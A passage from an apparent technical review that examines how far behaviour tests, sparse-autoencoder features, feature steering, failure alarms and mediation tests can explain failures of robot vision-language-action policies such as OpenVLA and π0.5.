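The delivery drone also presents practical obstacles. It accepts no instructions, so nobody can offer it either-or goals or tell it in advance how the weather will change. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter its surroundings, but every turn alters the drone's position. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that drops this assumption. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes its whole environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability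 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't.

The recovered model also describes the real environment, but an analyst explaining a crash would rather know about the policy's mistaken picture of that environment, if it has one. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers such a picture if the agent acts almost optimally given what it believes, but this assumes that the agent has a picture and uses it consistently. They also stress that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it, so a mechanist would still have no explanation.

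### Predicting behaviour in conditions nobody tested

Many analysts would accept not knowing a policy's mechanism if they could predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far observers can predict an agent's behaviour after watching it in only one environment. They assume, generously, that the observers know the agent's goal, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that environment and acts on those predictions.

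In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. The patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can observe. Two of the types naturally have a certain blood pressure, and the other three don't. Treatment A helps 40% of all patients and B helps 60%, so the system chooses B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them that blood pressure.

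Nobody has seen how the other three types respond at that blood pressure. In one model that fits all the data, B would now help 80% of patients and A 20%, while in another that fits equally well, B would help 40% and A 80%. The system may be using either model, so its past choices don't show which treatment it will pick. The data narrow the range of B's possible advantage over A only somewhat, from between −100 and +100 percentage points to between −40 and +80.

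If the system has learned a proxy for the patients' health, the range gets wider. If the proxy registers an improvement in at least 90% of the cases where a patient really improves, the guaranteed range is −64 to +82 points. If nothing connects the proxy to health, we can learn nothing about the choice from the data.

Watching the system in more environments narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new one, especially if observers have set some of the relevant conditions themselves. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system has no information about a change in its environment except that it happened, observers can't use its earlier behaviour to rule out any decision. When observers can reproduce the new condition, they can run the policy in it and see what it does. Bounds on the system's decisions therefore matter most for conditions that nobody can reproduce or has thought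 of.

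## What does looking inside the network add?

When test runs can't rule out all but one explanation, an analyst with access to the network can look for evidence in its activity. Suppose a robot arm reaches for a bowl and closes its gripper short of it. The network may have represented the bowl's position incorrectly, or it may have represented the position correctly and issued the command to close too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that an observer can't tell these faults apart, because the arm moves the same way in both cases. They use a method called MIND to look for the difference in the network's activity.

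### Turning activity into features

At each step of a run, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each patch of the camera image, each word of the instruction and each part of the next action. In OpenVLA, one of the robot policies in the study, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Because of superposition, a single number rarely stands for anything a person could name.

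A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature. For an activation x, the autoencoder works out how strongly each feature is on (α₁, α₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero) and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the directions and b is a constant. Training looks for the features that make this sum as small as possible:

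‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder is trained without labels for things like bowls or grippers. For OpenVLA it learned 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. On one group of tasks, the rebuilt activations missed about a fifth of the variation in the originals, so the features don't capture everything the network computes.

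### Giving a feature a name

Usually a person names a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active and describing what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed rule instead. Before examining any features, they listed concepts for states, such as "bowl grasped", and for decisions, such as "gripper closes next". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it. A feature can take a concept as its name if

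- the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature is on (precision), and
- the feature is on in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (recall).

If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The name must then pass the same test on held-out runs. For OpenVLA, these runs included new starting positions and a task the method had never used.

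Depending on the group of tasks, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features of OpenVLA kept their names from new starting positions. None of the policy's individual neurons passed, and neither did any feature from an untrained copy of it. (This doesn't refute Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main job, since that job may not be on the list of concepts.)

For the bowl, MIND compares two features. If "gripper closes next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, it reports an early decision to close. The reasoning is that if the network had the bowl's position wrong, "gripper near bowl" would have been on.

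An inactive feature is poor evidence that the network has not detected a condition. A feature can be named for a condition with a recall of only 5%, so one named for the gripper being near the bowl may be inactive in 95% of the cases where the gripper is there. Several features can share a name, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The other problem is that the naming rule compares features with the true state of the scene, not with the network's estimate of it. The two match in most runs but differ when the network misjudges a position. A feature that followed the mistaken estimate would be on while the concept was false, and the rule would count that against the feature. The rule may therefore discard some of the features that would reveal a misjudgement. Researchers could check this by altering the camera picture so that the bowl appears closer than it is, and seeing whether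 "gripper near bowl" comes on too soon.

### Do most features belong to particular scenes?

A feature helps to explain failures in new conditions only if it means the same thing there. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found that few features do. It calls a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many runs, and memorised if it responds to one run, one scene or a narrow variant of a task.

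The researchers labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest by how often, how strongly and for how long each was active. It classed 99.6% of OpenVLA's features as memorised. For π0.5, the figure was 97.4% in a version trained on a small set of simulated tasks and 89.2% in one trained on a much more varied set of real recordings. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers left ambiguous features out of the 30 and so trained the classifier only on clear cases. The classifier also classed some features as memorised that looked general to the researchers. The difference between the two versions of π0.5 is consistent with varied training producing more general features.

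Ahmed and colleagues reply that the result depends on how Swann and colleagues built their autoencoder. For each frame, Swann's team averaged the activations of all image patches and words into one vector, which mixes the few positions that carry information about the upcoming action with hundreds of image patches. MIND keeps the positions separate, uses a longer list of features and tests every name on new runs.

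The reply is plausible, but none of MIND's published ablations changes only the averaging. Swann and colleagues tried a partly separated version, with one vector per camera and one per word, and found its features promising but generally less interpretable.

The two results for OpenVLA are also closer than the dispute suggests. At most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (0.4%) kept their names in any group of tasks, and Swann and colleagues classed about 0.4% as general. These figures measure different things, since MIND's count leaves out any general feature that doesn't match a listed concept. But neither study shows that general features are common in OpenVLA. MIND does show that some of them have reliable names, which may be enough for a monitor.

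### What happens when researchers set a feature by hand

A feature's name only describes when it is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers steer it by changing its activity while the policy runs. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features of OpenVLA at 1.5 times the highest value they reached while the autoencoder was being fitted, and ran the policy on a task that MIND had not used before.

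The tests covered 14 motion concepts, such as "move up". For 12 of them, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Clamping other features, or pushing the activations in a random direction, raised it by at most 0.08. For the other two concepts, both downward movements, the share rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54.

Because this is an intervention, it supports the causal claim that these features can drive the arm. It doesn't show that they caused any particular failure. The clamp holds a feature at a level above anything recorded during fitting, and the feature's ordinary activity may have a much smaller effect. Closing the gripper is not among the 14 concepts, so the feature that matters most in the bowl example has not passed this test in OpenVLA.

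The results for π0.5 show why the test is necessary. One of its features predicts movement in the +x direction with high precision, but clamping it reduced the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. Another feature, named "−x" although it predicted −x movement too poorly to justify the name, raised the share of +x steps to 1.00 when clamped. Ahmed and colleagues don't consider the first feature's name mistaken, because directions trained on the correct labels show the same reversal. The name correctly describes what the feature predicts, but an engineer who suppressed the feature to stop an unwanted +x movement could make the movement worse.

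Swann and colleagues had similarly mixed results. When they strengthened a π0.5 feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the arm hovered above the object and did not pick it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying objects made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects. One explanation they offer is that "being predictive does not imply causality".

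All these tests took place in simulation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports steering a physical robot arm using directions inside a policy, but Ahmed and colleagues have not yet clamped MIND's features on a real robot.

### An alarm built from named features

MIND also uses the named features to detect failures as the robot works. For each feature, it records whether the feature is on, how much of the time it has been on over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. In the basic version, a logistic model combines these numbers into a score, and MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

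The researchers compared this alarm with one that reads the raw activations. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the alarm sounded.

| Policy and task | AUROC, named features | AUROC, raw activations | False alarms, named features | False alarms, raw activations |
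|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "Spatial" tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% |
| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
| OpenVLA, "Goal" tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2% | 3% |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% | 13% |
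| π0.5, physical robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% | 13% |

For π0.5 in simulation, 0.991 against 0.988 is a tie, since the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. Half the false alarms sounds like a clear advantage, but with 88 successful runs it means about three false alarms instead of five. The named features did give the alarm earlier, a median of 10 steps after the failure began compared with 25. (For this policy, a tree model replaced the logistic one.)

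On the physical robot, neither alarm was reliably better than chance. The operator stopped failing runs about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little of each failure to detect. The best of several variants chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid and gave a false alarm on one of eight successes. Its AUROC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, but picking the best of several variants tends to overstate performance.

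A monitor can raise an alarm without access to the network. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that detect failures from inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress. The main advantage of named features is therefore that they help explain the alarm.

The logistic model's score is a weighted sum, so MIND can divide it exactly among the concepts. In one OpenVLA failure, the decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence, and the inactivity of features that are normally always active accounted for 32%. A language model then turns the record into a short note.

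These percentages divide up a correlation, just as a regression on wind and fog would. They may also reflect effects of the failure instead of its causes. The logistic model was trained to detect failure using frames recorded after the failure had begun, when the gripper might already be empty or the arm stuck. A feature that responds to an empty gripper would then contribute heavily to the alarm without having caused the bad grasp. Image brightness in the dark-room tests had the same problem, because it depended partly on how the run had gone.

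The notes were also often wrong about the type of failure. They were correct in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record was correct in 16. On the physical robot, they were correct for three of the eight pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could score. Most of the language model's answers matched the record of features, so the main limit seems to be what the record contains. Ahmed and colleagues say that the record's concepts don't distinguish some types of failure.

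### A test from condition to feature to action

A stronger explanation would link a condition to a feature and the feature to the unsafe action. This is a mediation test, like the experiment that measured how much a door affected an agent's success by way of a key. For the robot arm, suppose analysts suspect that glare on the bowl makes the gripper close too early because it disturbs a feature for the bowl's position. They would

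1. run the policy with and without glare, keeping everything else the same, and compare how often the gripper closes early;
2. check that glare changes the feature before the gripper closes;
3. repeat the runs with glare while holding the feature at the value it would have without glare;
4. repeat the runs without glare while giving the feature the value it would have with glare.

A simulator can supply the values for steps 3 and 4 by rendering each frame with and without glare and passing both images through the network. Values from a separate run would not work, because the two runs diverge as soon as the arm moves differently.

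Here are some invented results:

| Glare | Feature | Runs in which the gripper closes early |
|---|---|---|
| No | Left alone | 5% |
| Yes | Left alone | 40% |
| Yes | Held at its value without glare | 12% |
| No | Set to its value with glare | 26% |

Glare adds 35 percentage points. Holding the feature fixed removes 28 of them, so the share of the effect that depends on the feature is

(40 − 12) / (40 − 5) = 80%

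Setting the feature when there is no glare adds 21 points, or 60% of the effect. The two shares can differ because the feature may do more harm when combined with other changes that glare causes. The 12% remaining in the third row is above 5%, so some of the effect reaches the gripper without going through this feature.

Holding the feature "gripper closes next" at a low value might prevent early closing whatever its cause, much as cutting the wire to the gripper's motor would, so analysts would learn almost nothing about why the command arose. A feature for the bowl's position is more informative because it comes earlier in the computation. Analysts would also need to hold unrelated features fixed in the same way, to check whether any disturbance of the network reduces early closing.

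A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that carries out this whole test on a named feature and an unsafe action, though several studies do parts of it.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traces how a condition leads to an action inside three robot policies. The researchers placed two objects, such as an apple and a banana, side by side and told the robot to pick up one of them. They then copied in activations from a run where the objects had traded places or the instruction named the other object. In the policy MolmoBot, 36 connections link the main network to the part that generates movements. Copying the activations at a single connection moved the planned reach more than half the way to the other object. When the named object and the layout both changed, so that the target stayed in the same place, copying had almost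 no effect. These connections therefore seem to carry the target's location rather than its identity.

An analyst would want to replace that kind of information in the bowl example. But the study copied whole activations instead of single features, covered only the start of each run, and examined which object the arm reached for, not unsafe actions.

*TAPDreamer* (2026) examines a case closer to a failure, in which a visible change to the scene altered a policy's actions. Restoring one internal branch of the network undid about 93% to 99% of the alteration, while restoring another undid 10% to 27%. This shows which branch carried most of the effect, but a branch is a large part of a network, so the result doesn't identify what information it carried.

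*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines almost the same fault as in the bowl example. The robots sometimes closed the gripper on empty air and carried on as if they were holding the object. The researchers selected five features, each tied to a region of the image, that were more active in these failures than in other runs. They retrained the policies to suppress those features and strengthen five associated with success. In simulation, the share of runs with this behaviour fell from 55.0% to 33.5%. Suppression alone reduced it to 36.8%, so strengthening the other five added little to the reduction.

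This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the policy according to the features changed its behaviour. But the researchers suppressed all five features together, and retraining alters the network's weights, which can affect much more than those features. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds learned corrections to a policy's internal state. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 49.5% to 60.5%, but the corrections don't isolate a feature either.

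Lee and colleagues ran some of their tests under changed lighting and backgrounds, so they had suitable conditions for a mediation test. But they chose the features by how the runs ended, not by whether the light or background changed the features' activity. Their results therefore don't show whether a change of light turns these features on, or whether keeping them off would stop a robot in that light from closing its gripper on nothing.
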